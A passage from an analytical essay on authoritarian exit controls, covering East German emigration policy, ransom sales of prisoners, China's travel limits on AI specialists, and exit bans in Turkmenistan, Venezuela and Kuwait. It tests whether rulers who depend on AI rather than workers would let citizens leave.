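Labor was not the only motive, because mass flight also embarrassed a government that claimed to be popular and to have a better system than the West. The government also needed Soviet support to build the Wall. Major, in *The Berlin Wall crisis*, notes that historians traditionally treated the years 1958 to 1961 in Berlin as a showdown between Washington and Moscow. The embarrassment of mass flight doesn't depend on whether the people fleeing are useful, so it counts against step 1 in its simplest form. But the government's treatment of pensioners three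 years after the Wall went up suggests that labor weighed more heavily.

### The pensioners' exception

On 9 September 1964 the East German cabinet decided that pensioners (women from 60, men from 65) could visit relatives in the West for up to four weeks a year. Deutschlandmuseum's *Freedom of travel for East German pensioners* explains that applicants needed an invitation from West German relatives, and that pensioners without family there had to wait another twenty years. Time's *East Germany* described thousands registering as soon as they could. Press' *101,000 Spend Day In East Berlin* (1964), a New Zealand newspaper report, counted nearly 7,000 pensioners arriving in the first six days that November. Within two months almost a quarter of a million had visited West Berlin.

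The government knew that some pensioners would not come back. *Travel permits for East German pensioners*, a page on the history website The Berlin Wall, says officials saw little risk because the economy had little need of elderly people and only one in a thousand stayed in the West. That would be about 250 of the first quarter of a million. *East Germans Still Fleeing to West*, an NZPA-Reuter news report from October 1965, gives figures that would allow a higher number. About 200 people a month were then reaching West Berlin by "normal" means, including both pensioners who had decided to stay and ethnic Germans with exit permits from Polish or Soviet territory. Even if all of them had been pensioners, that would have been only 2,400 a year.

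Deutschlandmuseum doubts the suggestion that East Germany hoped to save money on pensions, because old people were unlikely to abandon their children in the East and because pensions were low. Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts the average East German pension at 445 marks a month in 1989, or 5,340 marks a year. At that rate, if 2,400 pensioners stayed in the West, the state would have saved less than 13 million marks a year, which is under one mark for each of its roughly 17 million inhabitants. Pensions in 1964 were lower still. This rough estimate leaves out medical care and the apartments that emigrants freed, but the total savings were probably small. The state seems to have let pensioners travel because losing them cost it little, and those who came home brought Western goods.

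This is the clearest case so far of rulers releasing people because they had no use for their labor. The terms were bearable, since pensioners could leave and return every year. They also had an unusually good place to go, because West German law gave people who came from the East a pension for the years they had worked in the East, even though West Germany had never received their labor. It did so because it regarded them as Germans, and few other people whose labor is not needed could count on such a claim.

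Nearly every pensioner who visited West Germany went home, even though the standard of living there was much higher. Their children and grandchildren were of working age and could not follow them. When a government keeps people's relatives from leaving because it needs their labor, leaving becomes far less attractive to the rest of the family, even if they are free to go.

### How officials chose among applicants

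Pensioners were only some of the people East Germany let out. From 1962 to 1988 the government let an average of 25,000 people a year emigrate for good, more than five times as many as left without permission. In 1971 it drew up a secret list of acceptable reasons for leaving, which covered pensioners, disabled people and those who wanted to join family or marry abroad. In 1976 the interior minister said privately that hostile or criminal people who kept asking to leave should be allowed to go. A 1977 directive let people leave if this would prevent a danger to public order. It told officials to consider whether an applicant's stated motives were genuine and whether attempts to discipline him had worked.

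The political scientists Michel, Miller and Peters (2023) call this policy a targeted safety valve, meaning that a government picks out its opponents and lets them leave. Exile costs less than imprisoning people or buying them off, and it deprives an opposition of its most determined members. But it also rewards opposition, which gives people who only want to travel a reason to make trouble. Michel and colleagues argue that governments deal with this by punishing opponents who apply, while sparing people they are glad to lose for economic reasons, such as pensioners. Applicants with mild grievances give up after the first interrogation or accept the offer of a better apartment. Those who apply again after losing their jobs have shown that they will keep making trouble if they stay. Officials don't need this test for pensioners, because people can't fake their age the way they can fake opposition.

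To test whether officials behaved this way, Michel and colleagues sampled files from the Berlin archive, which lists 27,856 that were open at some point between 1980 and 1989. They drew 600 at random, in proportion to the number of files open and decisions made each year. Of these, 540 were emigration applications, totaling more than 20,000 pages. Privacy rules barred copying, so German-speaking assistants read the files in the archive and recorded the details by hand.

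For each applicant, the researchers recorded whether the state formally approved the request, counting withdrawn and undecided applications as refusals. They counted surveillance or imprisonment as punishment only if it came in response to the application. Opposition meant open acts, such as joining a group critical of the regime, protesting, quitting a job or the ruling party for political reasons, or contacting a Western politician, embassy or journalist. They then estimated how each of these factors changed the outcome of a first application, holding constant the year, the applicant's sex, age and occupation, and the length of the file. Officials approved 29 percent of first applications and put 59 percent of first applicants under surveillance or in prison.

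| Comparison between first-time applicants | Chance of approval | Chance of surveillance or prison |
|---|---|---|
| Any open opposition, against none | 11.9 points higher | 15.5 points higher |
| The most threatening kinds of opposition, against none | 20 points higher | 23.3 points higher |
| Professionals, against the unemployed | less than half as high | 18.2 points lower |
| People over 60, against younger people | just above 60%, against about 25% | much lower |

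Opponents thus had a better chance of leaving, though they fared worse until they left. Opposition raised the chance of leaving nearly three times as much for people applying for at least the fourth time as for first-time applicants, which fits the idea that officials were testing persistence. Private dislike of socialism made no difference. Applicants who complained about work or housing were less likely to get out than others, probably because the state could hope to satisfy them at home.

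The result for professionals is less certain than the one for opposition. Just over 5 percent of applicants were professionals, fewer than thirty people, so the estimate relies on the general trend across four classes of occupation. Education and branch of industry had no clear effect once occupation was taken into account, which surprised Michel and colleagues. Still, the files contain direct evidence that officials considered the need for applicants' work, since they refused doctors and nurses on the ground that their patients would suffer. All the files come from East Berlin, and officials in the countryside may have made different choices.

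East Germany let opponents leave, whereas Maravall Buckwalter and colleagues found that troublesome provinces in Spain had less assisted emigration. This may be because Spanish workers were likely to come home, perhaps with new ideas, while East Germans who emigrated had almost no chance of returning. A government has less to fear from letting opponents go if it can keep them from coming back.

The terms of release were often unbearable. Applicants could lose their jobs, be pushed into manual work and face years of interrogations. Between 1960 and 1989 East Germany imprisoned about 110,000 people for political crimes, and by one estimate 40 to 75 percent of them faced charges that included trying to leave. This harshness was meant to stop useful workers from posing as opponents to get out. Rulers who needed no workers would not have that reason to make leaving hard, so in this respect East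 Germany may give too gloomy a picture of the future in the hopeful reply.

### What the releases did to those who stayed

People also learned from the policy how to get out. The political scientist Hans Lueders studied a wave of departures that began when East Germany ran short of foreign money. Western lenders had cut off credit to the communist countries, and in 1983 West Germany offered two loans of a billion marks each on several conditions, including easier emigration. The Soviet Union, which wanted an arms agreement with the West, also pressed East Germany to make concessions. In September 1983 East Germany created its first legal basis for emigration, which covered people with family abroad.

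Many East Germans had a relative in the West and interpreted the rule generously. First applications rose from about 10,300 a year to 57,600 in 1984. Some 65,200 more people left in 1984 and 1985 than would have left at the earlier rate. In the first half of 1983, pensioners made up 40.5 percent of emigrants and former prisoners another 10.5 percent. A year later the two groups together made up less than 10 percent, and three-quarters of emigrants were of working age. So the state was willing to let useful people leave when it needed money badly enough.

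Lueders tested whether the departures had calmed the places that people left. He used the state's crime database, which recorded offenses by county, including attempts to cross the border illegally. Crime was a reasonable measure of whether the policy was working, because people applying to leave often broke the law to prove they were serious, and officials hoped to get rid of criminals. He compared counties with above-median emigration in 1984 with the rest, before and after the wave.

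The following year, in the counties that had lost more people, border offenses fell by about 15 percent relative to their earlier average, and other political offenses fell by about 13 percent. The pattern reversed from 1987. Over the whole period after the wave, border offenses in those counties rose by more than 200 percent relative to the others, and across the country they rose from about 5,000 a year to more than 13,200. Petitions about exit visas also rose by about half in the high-emigration counties.

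Ordinary crime fell by about 9 percent in the same counties, but the drop disappears when Lueders counts crimes per inhabitant, so it may only reflect the smaller population. The border results hold per inhabitant too. The number of successful escapes also rose, which would be odd if recorded border offenses had increased only because guards became stricter.

Lueders offers two explanations. Emigrants gave their friends and relatives contacts in the West, and they showed their neighbors which behavior had worked. An internal government report estimated that each exit usually produced one or two new applicants. If officials approved roughly a third of these, as they did in the Berlin sample, the policy would have created about as many disappointed applicants as it removed. Releasing a few people from a closed country can therefore increase the pressure on its rulers.

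The effect on the government's survival is harder to judge. Stiftung Berliner Mauer, the foundation that maintains the Berlin Wall memorial, says the movement to leave played an important part in the collapse of 1989. Thousands fled through Hungary or occupied West German embassies that year, while others marched at home for democracy and the right to travel. But research that Michel and colleagues cite found that the 1989 protests were smaller in places that had lost more people earlier in the decade. Dissident groups complained that their members kept leaving for the West. The party leader, Erich Honecker, said he would not "shed a single tear" for people who wanted to leave.

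This kind of backfire was dangerous to East Germany because it needed most of the people asking to leave. A state that needed none of them would still care about the disorder applicants caused, but it could end that disorder by approving every application. Lueders's findings therefore show the limits of selective release by a state that depends on its workers, and they leave step 2 largely unchanged.

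### Payment for release

East Germany also sold the release of political prisoners to West Germany, beginning in 1963. Miniatur Wunderland's *1962*, part of a timeline by a Hamburg model-railway exhibition, gives a figure of 500 to 1,500 prisoners a year, which is consistent with the usual total of about 33,000 by 1989. West Germany paid over three billion marks for prisoners and family reunions, mostly in goods and through church organizations. The sociologist Steven Pfaff estimates that only about 5 percent of successful emigrations involved a ransom, and Michel and colleagues found references to payment in about 2 percent of their files.

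The state's willingness to sell is easiest to understand in the case of prisoners. They contributed little to the economy, and Erich Mielke, head of the state security service, complained to his colleagues that "they are eating our food". By his reasoning, releasing them would have benefited the state even without payment, and payment increased the benefit.

Romania's communist government also charged for emigration, on a larger scale. For more than two decades it took payment for letting Jews and ethnic Germans leave. For Jewish emigrants it accepted livestock and farm equipment at first, and later cash. West Germany paid for ethnic Germans under confidential agreements. Around 1970 the price depended on schooling, from less than 2,000 marks for a person without special training to about 11,000 for a university graduate. From the late 1970s the price was a flat rate per person. More than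 200,000 ethnic Germans had left by 1989. In 1982 Romania also demanded that emigrants repay the cost of their education in foreign currency, but it dropped the demand when the United States threatened to withdraw Romania's trade privileges.

A charge for education looks like compensation for lost labor, since Romania had paid for an engineer's training and another country would benefit from it. If machines did the engineer's work, that part of the price would disappear, because neither government would gain from his labor. The price would then be only what someone abroad would pay for reasons other than work. West Germany paid for ethnic Germans who were no use to its economy, including the old and the sick, because it felt responsible for them. Israel had a similar commitment to Jews in Romania.

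People without labor value can therefore have a ransom value, which weakens step 2. In the game, a state for which the citizen is a burden gets 0.5 if she stays and 1 if she goes. Suppose it expects her relatives or a foreign government to pay 0.8 if it holds out for a while. It would end up with the 1 it took from her plus the 0.8, minus the 0.5 it costs to keep her in the meantime. That total of 1.3 is more than the 1 it would get by letting her go immediately, so the state keeps someone it has no use for until the money arrives. If nobody would pay more than 0.5, waiting isn't worth the expense and the state lets her leave at once.

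So the people outsiders care about most may find it hardest to leave for free. Their rulers may also arrest people to sell them, and may mistreat them on purpose, since a foreign government will pay more to rescue people from misery than from boredom. But a seller has a reason to keep its captives alive, and people with no ransom value lack that protection. The ransoms got tens of thousands of prisoners and several hundred thousand other people out of two dictatorships, and it is hard to say that they would have been better off if nobody had paid.

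How much this would matter in an economy run by machines depends on what the rulers still want. East Germany and Romania were both desperate for hard currency. A government with a large income from AI might not bother to hold anyone for money, but it could still want something from other governments. The Jackson–Vanik amendment, a 1974 American law, made normal trade with communist countries depend on freer emigration, and observers noticed that the number of Jews leaving the Soviet Union tended to rise and fall with American trade. Rulers can trade the freedom of a group that other countries care about for a treaty or an end to sanctions, as well as for cash.

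### China's limits on AI specialists

The Chinese government also treats citizens differently according to their value to the state, though its border is far more open than East Germany's was. Most Chinese people who can get a passport and a foreign visa may travel. By May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies had begun to require approval for foreign trips by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that senior researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the government has not published its criteria.

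Such limits were familiar to Chinese academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. According to Fortune (2026), the focus on AI and the extension to private business, including start-up founders, were new. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, interprets this as a sign that Beijing now treats technical talent itself as a strategic asset.

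The American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots, for about $2 billion, and the deal seems to have made Chinese officials more worried. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese body that advises on export controls. The government blocked the purchase in April.

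By late September the controls had spread to families. 黃 (2026), *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese news report based on Bloomberg's work, reports that the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now need permission even for short trips abroad. It adds that this is not a complete ban and may not apply to the families of everyone under restriction. Even if the state has no use for these relatives' labor, an executive whose children are in Beijing is more likely to come back. This gives a government a second reason, besides ransom, to hold people whose labor it doesn't need. East German pensioners were tied to their working-age children in the same way, but the state restricted the children's travel instead.

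Such controls can also drive people away. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same reporting, repeats the suggestion that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. An engineer who expects to become valuable has a reason to leave before the restrictions apply to them.

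### Exit bans without a wall

In July 2026 China's premier signed a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), is mostly about safety warnings for travelers and mentions only that the rules refine "restrictive measures". According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), ministries may bar people from leaving if they have broken rules on exporting technology in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security, and the article sets no time limit on these bans. People who have committed offenses abroad against national security can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return.

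The Chinese internet regulator said the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travelers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). 宋 and 管 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, agree in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not generally require people to get permission to leave. A ministry can thus stop one engineer from leaving while millions of other people still travel.

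Stopping people from leaving takes much less effort now than it did in East Germany, which built a wall, put a second one behind it and posted armed guards along both. Its security service filled 125 miles of shelves with paper. In China, the body that decides on an exit ban notifies the immigration authorities, who stop the person at the border, where travelers have to show their documents anyway. Officials may also require applicants to hand over electronic data to support their reasons for travel. Michel and colleagues expect digital records of people's movements, friends and opinions to make it easier for governments to decide who gets a passport or boards a plane.

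Cheaper enforcement both strengthens and weakens the hopeful reply. East Germany had no inexpensive way to hold its engineers while letting everyone else leave, so it trapped most people of working age. A government that can stop individuals has less reason to confine a whole population to keep a few specialists, which helps people whose work it does not need. But when stopping one more person costs almost nothing, a small reason is enough, such as an unpaid debt, a relative abroad who criticizes the government, or the chance of a ransom. The Chinese regulation also lets officials withhold notice of a ban if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people may learn of the ban only when they try to leave.

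## Turkmenistan and Venezuela: two states living on oil and gas

China's newest travel limits target specialists whose knowledge the government wants to keep. In Turkmenistan, a former Soviet republic in Central Asia, officials have also stopped students, the wives of foreigners and the goalkeeper of the national football team from leaving. The Turkmen government lives largely on gas, most of which it sells to China, so its income depends little on most people's work. If rulers hold people mainly for their labor, as step 1 of the hopeful reply assumes, a gas state should be among the most willing to let them leave. Venezuela's rulers lived on oil and let millions leave. How much labor each government needed doesn't easily explain why they acted differently.

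### How Turkmen officials stop people

Fergana's *Turkmen.news Journalist Nurgeldy Halykhov Barred from Leaving Turkmenistan* explains that Turkmen law guarantees citizens the right to leave and lists the grounds on which officials may restrict it. In practice the migration service does as it likes. *TURKMENISTAN*, an older report by the religious freedom monitor Forum 18, quotes one of the service's officials as saying "we decide" who may leave. The official declined to explain how the blacklist works.

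Passport applicants in Turkmenistan wait as long as two years unless they pay a bribe, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025). Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) describes airport officials who turned back travelers with passports over an unclear stamp, a misprint or an old breach of another country's immigration rules. In February 2025 officials twice kept a 40-year-old woman off a flight to Türkiye, giving as their reason that her children were in Turkmenistan. Chinese officials, by contrast, seem to treat children at home as security for a parent's return.

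Turkmenistan keeps a list of people who may not leave the country. Border police once cleared Ruslan Tukhbatullin's daughter for a flight to Istanbul, then told him that he and his nine-year-old son could not leave. His brother did human rights work in exile, and Human Rights Watch called the ban an obvious attempt to retaliate against the brother. Other bans cover whole age groups. Sources in the migration service told Radio Azatlyk, the Turkmen service of the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), that young women were banned from leaving in 2018 and that everyone under 40 was later removed from flights en masse. The Times of Central Asia, which repeats the report, adds that officials receive such orders by word of mouth. Travelers usually learn of a ban at the airport and lose the money they paid for the trip.

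Turkmen officials also pressure people who have already left. Consulates refuse to renew passports and tell citizens to apply at home, according to Human Rights Watch's *Severe Hardship for Turkmens Arbitrarily Denied Passport Renewal Abroad* (2024). In three cases, consular staff also refused birth certificates to children born in Türkiye. Turkmens in Türkiye without valid passports become undocumented migrants, with little access to legal work, health care or schools. In 2021 the authorities began stamping extensions into passports with expiry dates between 2020 and 2024, but Human Rights Watch says this did not help people who had lost their passports before then.

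Turkmens who go home to renew a passport may not get out again. Zulfiya Kazhyr returned in summer 2024. That September officials barred her and her daughter, a Turkish citizen, from flying back to Türkiye, and they did not let them leave until July 2025. The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmen Authorities Prevent Turkmen-Turkish Family Reunifications* (2024) reports similar complaints from Turkish men about their Turkmen wives. Human Rights Watch thinks refusals to renew passports abroad are an attempt to make people return. The treatment of those who do return is consistent with this, since rulers who were indifferent to their citizens abroad would have no reason to stop a woman from going back to her husband.

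### Whom they stop

Turkmenistan has long stopped students from leaving to study abroad. Human Rights Watch (2009) reported that officials had stopped hundreds that summer, at airports and land borders, on their way to universities in Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Kazakhstan, Turkey and the United States. In autumn 2022 an eyewitness told RFE/RL that migration officials were taking students off planes "en masse". The officials said they were stopping only those whose universities Turkmenistan did not recognize. In August 2026, as the academic year approached, Radio Azatlyk reported more young people missing their flights from Ashgabat, the capital. In September several residents of the eastern region of Lebap told Radio Azatlyk that officials were also stopping people who had finished their studies abroad.

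Critics of the government face the strictest bans on leaving. Nurgeldy Khalykov spent four years in prison, officially for fraud, after sending an exiled news outlet a photograph of a visiting World Health Organization delegation. He was released in June 2024 and obtained a visa to work in the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025, border officials searched him, questioned him at length and refused to let him board. A court later ordered the migration service to give its legal grounds. In December 2025 the service told him only that his departure would "contradict national security", according to Human Rights Watch's *Lives Destroyed for Speaking Out* (2026).

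Another former prisoner, a lawyer named Allaberdyev, got a five-year travel ban when he was freed in an amnesty in 2022. No employer will hire him as a lawyer, and officials have refused to let him go abroad for medical treatment. The state gets almost nothing from his work, and its police have to spend time supervising him. According to Step 2, rulers would be glad to see such a man leave.

The journalist Soltan Achilova is an even clearer exception. She was in her seventies when officials invalidated her passport at the airport in 2023, as she was leaving for a human rights award ceremony. A year later they took her from her home and kept her in a hospital for infectious diseases to stop her from travelling to Geneva. East Germany let people her age leave because it had no use for their work. The Turkmen government had no use for Achilova's work either, but it stopped her from leaving because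 it cared what she might say in Geneva.

Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* also describes exit bans on suspected dissenters and their relatives. In September 2026 the exile outlet Turkmen.news found three former servicemen whom officials had barred from leaving. According to Radio Azatlyk, the law permits this only in a few situations, such as when the man knows state secrets.

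### How good the evidence is

Nobody outside the government knows how many people officials have stopped from leaving. Outsiders cannot investigate freely in Turkmenistan, so nearly all the evidence comes from exile news outlets with unnamed sources inside the country and from human rights groups that partly rely on those outlets. For its work on passports, Human Rights Watch interviewed 17 Turkmens in Türkiye and received information from 40 more interviews by an exile group, the Turkmenistan Helsinki Foundation. All of these people had managed to leave. Their accounts show that officials stop travelers and how they do it, but not what share they turn back.

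Many Turkmens do get out. RFE/RL has written of a population decline of millions, though the December 2022 census gave an official total of about seven million residents. In October 2026, Radio Azatlyk reported that security officers were questioning the relatives of people who had gone to work in Russia and Ukraine, to find out whether those workers were involved in the war. Officials stop many people from leaving, often unpredictably, and let many others go.

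Foreign governments have also made it harder to leave. Türkiye ended visa-free entry for Turkmens in September 2022. Turkish authorities have detained several activists as threats to public security. Two bloggers, Alisher Sakhatov and Abdulla Orusov, vanished in Türkiye on the same day in July 2025, after the country's highest court had suspended their deportation. Russia sent back another activist at Turkmenistan's request. In June 2026 a flight from Istanbul brought home about 100 deported Turkmens, and Turkmenistan's national security ministry questioned them at the airport, according to Radio Azattyq's *Из Турции депортировали около 100 граждан Туркменистана*.

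### Whether Turkmenistan needs their work

The Turkmen government still uses some people's labor, so the country is an imperfect test of step 2. Young men must serve in the army, with no civilian alternative. Every autumn officials make public employees pick cotton. Teachers and doctors were exempt until the 2025 harvest. Some graduates who return from foreign universities cannot get their military papers, and recruitment offices have sometimes told them that this is punishment for avoiding service by staying abroad, as Radio Azatlyk reported in November 2026. The government may stop male students from leaving partly to keep conscripts at home.

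It can't be the main reason for the bans, because officials have also stopped young women, a nine-year-old and an elderly journalist from leaving. The cotton harvest explains the bans even less. In the northern province of Dashoguz, officials reportedly took money from people who refused to pick and said it would pay for replacements. If replacements are available for hire, the state is not short of workers, and forced picking works partly as a tax. A doctor who had emigrated could not pay it, but the loss to a government with gas income would be small.

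### Venezuela: millions leave

Oil brought Venezuela about 95 percent of its export earnings in the early 2010s. The oil price fell in 2014, after years of mismanagement, and by 2021 the economy had lost roughly three-quarters of its output. By the end of 2024, a United Nations platform that tracks Venezuelan migrants counted about 7.9 million worldwide, including 2.8 million in Colombia and 1.7 million in Peru. That is more than a fifth of the people who would otherwise be living in Venezuela. The total combines host governments' figures, so it probably includes some people who have since moved on or gone home, and it misses some who have no papers.

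Nicolás Maduro's government never prohibited emigration. Maduro played down the numbers, mocked emigrants for cleaning toilets abroad and from 2018 offered free flights home, which brought back only a tiny fraction of them. He did close the border with Colombia in 2015 and again in 2019, during disputes over smuggling and foreign aid, but the border is about 2,200 kilometers long and people crossed on unofficial trails, often paying armed groups. The government tolerated emigration partly because it would have had great difficulty stopping it.

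Passports were the main official obstacle to leaving Venezuela. For several years a new one cost about $200, while the monthly minimum wage was worth $30 or less. Passport offices ran out of materials, and people paid bribes well above the official price to avoid waiting months or years. Like the Passenger Vessels Act, this made leaving more expensive without forbidding it, and the poor were hit hardest. But Venezuelan officials seem to have wanted the fees and bribes, and there is little sign that they wanted to keep workers. After the disputed 2024 election, the government also cancelled the passports of dozens of activists and journalists.

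The first people to leave were often those the state most needed. After a strike in 2002–03, Maduro's predecessor, Hugo Chávez, dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company, and many of its engineers found work abroad. Thousands of doctors followed during the economic collapse, and by the late 2010s poor families were walking to Colombia and beyond. Oil output fell from around three million barrels a day at the turn of the century to well under one million in 2020 because of poor maintenance, American sanctions and the loss of skilled staff. Chávez drove out the engineers because he thought they were his enemies. Step 1 would not predict this, because a government living on oil should try hardest to keep its oil engineers.

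### What emigration did for Maduro

Emigration probably helped Maduro in some ways. It took away many of his opponents, and voting from abroad was hard. Only about 69,000 of the several million Venezuelan adults abroad managed to register for the July 2024 presidential election. The money that emigrants sent home also kept families fed when the state could not. Most estimates for the early 2020s are between $3 billion and $5 billion a year, and $4 billion would be about $500 per emigrant.

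Maduro seems to have lost that election anyway. The electoral authority declared him the winner with about 52 percent but never published detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, with about 67 percent. Bringing families back together was one of the opposition's main promises, so emigration may have lost Maduro votes among the parents and grandparents who stayed behind. Emigration had a similar effect in the East German counties where more people asked to leave after their neighbors had gone. Maduro stayed in office because the army and police supported him and arrested about two thousand people. He lost power in January 2026, when American forces seized him in Caracas and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over.

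### How Venezuela's neighbors changed their minds

In 2021 Colombia's government offered Venezuelans a permit to live and work there for up to ten years, and it has issued roughly two million. Colombia had reasons to be generous, since many Colombians had fled to Venezuela during their own civil conflict, the president at the time was hostile to Maduro, and mass deportation across the Venezuelan border would hardly have worked. The offer covered people who had arrived by the end of January 2021 and those who came through official crossings in the following two years. Most people who came later had no comparable route to legal status. All the permits expire in 2031, so a Venezuelan who received one in 2023 got eight years.

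Peru, Chile and Ecuador had tightened their rules earlier, by requiring visas from 2019. Applicants generally needed a passport, which the Venezuelan government made scarce and expensive. Some countries accepted expired passports for a time, but in general a poor Venezuelan could leave without papers and then had no legal way to enter another country. A government that lets everyone leave can therefore still make step 4 fail by making passports hard to get.

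By the end of 2025, the political mood in much of the region had turned against migrants. José Antonio Kast won Chile's presidency that December after promising to expel migrants without papers. Weeks earlier, Peru had declared an emergency on its border with Chile because it expected those migrants to head north. The United States had let about 600,000 Venezuelans stay under a temporary program. The Trump administration moved to end the program in 2025, and the Supreme Court let the administration proceed.

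These deportations gave Maduro bargaining power, because a country can deport people only if another will receive them. In February 2025 President Trump cited Maduro's slowness in taking Venezuelans back as one reason for canceling the license that let the American company Chevron export Venezuelan oil. Rulers who have no use for their emigrants can therefore demand concessions for readmitting them, much as East Germany and Romania charged for letting people leave. What happens to the emigrants then depends on a bargain between two governments that don't want them.

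### What other autocracies do

Miller and Peters, two of the political scientists who worked on the Berlin files, compare autocracies more broadly in *Restraining the Huddled Masses* (2020). They argue that a ruler who lets people leave keeps a more loyal population and gains investment, trade and remittances. The risk is that his citizens will see democracy abroad and bring or send the idea home.

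To test this, Miller and Peters used fifty years of data on migration between pairs of countries. Because actual emigration already reflects the ruler's policy, they used geography and social and economic conditions to estimate how many people would be expected to leave each country and where they would go. Countries were more likely to become democratic, and rulers restricted emigration more, when more of the expected emigrants would go to democracies. Autocracies lasted longer and allowed freer exit when more people were likely to leave for economic reasons.

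Neither Turkmenistan nor Venezuela fits this pattern well. Turkmens go mostly to Russia and Türkiye. Russia is a dictatorship, and Türkiye's elections have become steadily less fair. Venezuelans went mostly to democracies, yet their government let them go. Averages over many countries allow for exceptions, and Maduro was also poorly placed to guard his borders. The Turkmen government may fear any country where its citizens can read uncensored news, democratic or not.

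Oil and gas income could push a ruler's emigration policy either way. It reduces his need for workers, which the hopeful reply relies on, but it also reduces his need for remittances, which Miller and Peters count among the reasons to let people leave. A poor autocracy without oil may allow emigration because families live on the money from abroad and the ruler can then spend less on them. A government with plenty of gas loses little if that money stops. The same would be true of a government living on AI, so needing fewer workers might not make it more willing to let them leave.

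Sitaula (2025) studied autocracies from 1946 to 2010 in her doctoral thesis at Auckland University of Technology, *Understanding Emigration Policy Variation in Authoritarian Regimes*. She found that regimes relying heavily on repression had stricter exit rules, while those relying on co-optation (winning people over with jobs, money or a share of power) had looser ones. Regimes that concentrated power in one leader strongly tended to have strict exit rules. The results were less clear for legitimation, or how far a regime rests on its claim to deserve power.

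These findings fit Turkmenistan, where one family has ruled by repression since 2006. They fit Venezuela less well, because Maduro's rule grew more repressive while people left in large numbers, though this happened after Sitaula's data end. The link with repression is also partly true by definition, because stopping people at the airport is itself repression. Sitaula's measure of exit policy comes from V-Dem, a database that relies heavily on expert ratings, and experts who consider a government brutal may rate its exit policy harshly too. Still, a ruler's methods of control seem to matter for exit policy in ways that the value of labor does not capture.

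### Kuwait: fewer citizens

Kuwait's citizens are free to travel, and the state supports them generously from oil income. They make up about 1.5 million of nearly five million residents, and most of those who work have government jobs. In 2024 the emir suspended parliament, and the government began to revoke citizenship on an unprecedented scale for the country. By May 2025, press counts based on official decrees had passed 37,000 people, at least 26,000 of them women, and some later counts are close to 50,000. The exact number is uncertain because a decree against one person can also apply to unnamed relatives who got their citizenship through him.

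Many of those who lost their citizenship were women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaiti men. Others, according to the government, had obtained it by fraud or held a second citizenship, which Kuwait forbids. Saving money does not seem to be the main purpose. Removing 37,000 people from 1.5 million would raise each remaining citizen's share by only about 2.5 percent if total spending stayed the same, and the authorities promised that many of the women could keep their pay and benefits. The emir has described the campaign as returning the country to its original people. But a ruler who wanted to save money could strip citizenship from many more people in the same way.

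A state that finds its people expensive can, as Kuwait did, cancel their citizenship and what it owes them, and let them stay on as foreigners. They may then find it harder to leave. Many of the women who lost Kuwaiti citizenship had given up an earlier nationality to get it, and had no valid passport until their first country took them back. Kuwait already had about 100,000 stateless residents, known as bidoon, whom it has refused to recognize as citizens since independence. In 2014 a Kuwaiti official suggested getting them citizenship of the Comoros, a poor island state off East Africa. The United Arab Emirates had already bought Comorian passports for thousands of its own stateless residents, though nobody expected them to move there. Such a passport makes people legal foreigners in the country where they were born without giving them another place to live.

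### Reasons to hold people that do not depend on labor

Some of the Turkmen government's motives would disappear if labor lost its value. If machines guarded the country and picked its cotton, the government would no longer need conscripts or public employees for those jobs. Its other motives would remain, and the game between citizen and state can show how strong they need to be.

As before, the state gets 1 + L if the citizen stays, where L is the value of her staying, and 1 if she leaves. Let k be what the state loses if she leaves, apart from her work, for example because she will publish criticism abroad. If holding her reduces the state's payoff by 0.05, the state gets 1 + L − 0.05 by holding her and 1 − k by letting her go. L is negative in every row below, so none of these people is useful to the state.

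| Person | L | k | State gets by holding | State gets by letting go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no politics and no relatives abroad | −0.1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |
| A journalist who would publish abroad | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| The brother of an exiled activist | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| An opponent who can organize protests at home | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

The first person can leave, as the hopeful reply predicts. The journalist cannot, although the state would save money if she went. Holding the activist's brother is useful to the state because the exiled activist knows what could happen to him and may stay quiet as a result. The last row may explain why East Germany released opponents while the Turkmen government holds them. East Germany's opponents could cause trouble at home, and West German television already told its viewers about the country's problems. Turkmenistan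 has no independent press and hardly any organized opposition, so a critic does little harm inside the country. Abroad, he can give exile outlets much of what the world learns about it.

Emigration can hurt a state even if the people who leave never criticize it. Some Turkmens suspected that officials stopped students from leaving in 2022 because the December census was about to reveal how many people had gone. People add to a census total whatever their work is worth. Rulers who like to present their country as prosperous may be embarrassed when many people leave, as East Germany was by mass flight.

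Officials can also profit from exit controls that do nothing for the state. A passport clerk who takes bribes has a reason to keep passports scarce, and if machines did most of the work, bribes might be one of the few things he could still get from people with savings or relatives abroad. The authorities also reportedly began in 2024 to take the passports of people with unpaid bank loans who tried to leave, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Turkmenistan Escalates Crackdown on Citizens Looking to Emigrate Abroad*. In the 1850s, by contrast, landlords' agents on the island of Lewis pushed tenants in debt to emigrate. The Turkmen policy makes less sense as a way of recovering the loans, because many of these people want to go abroad to earn more.

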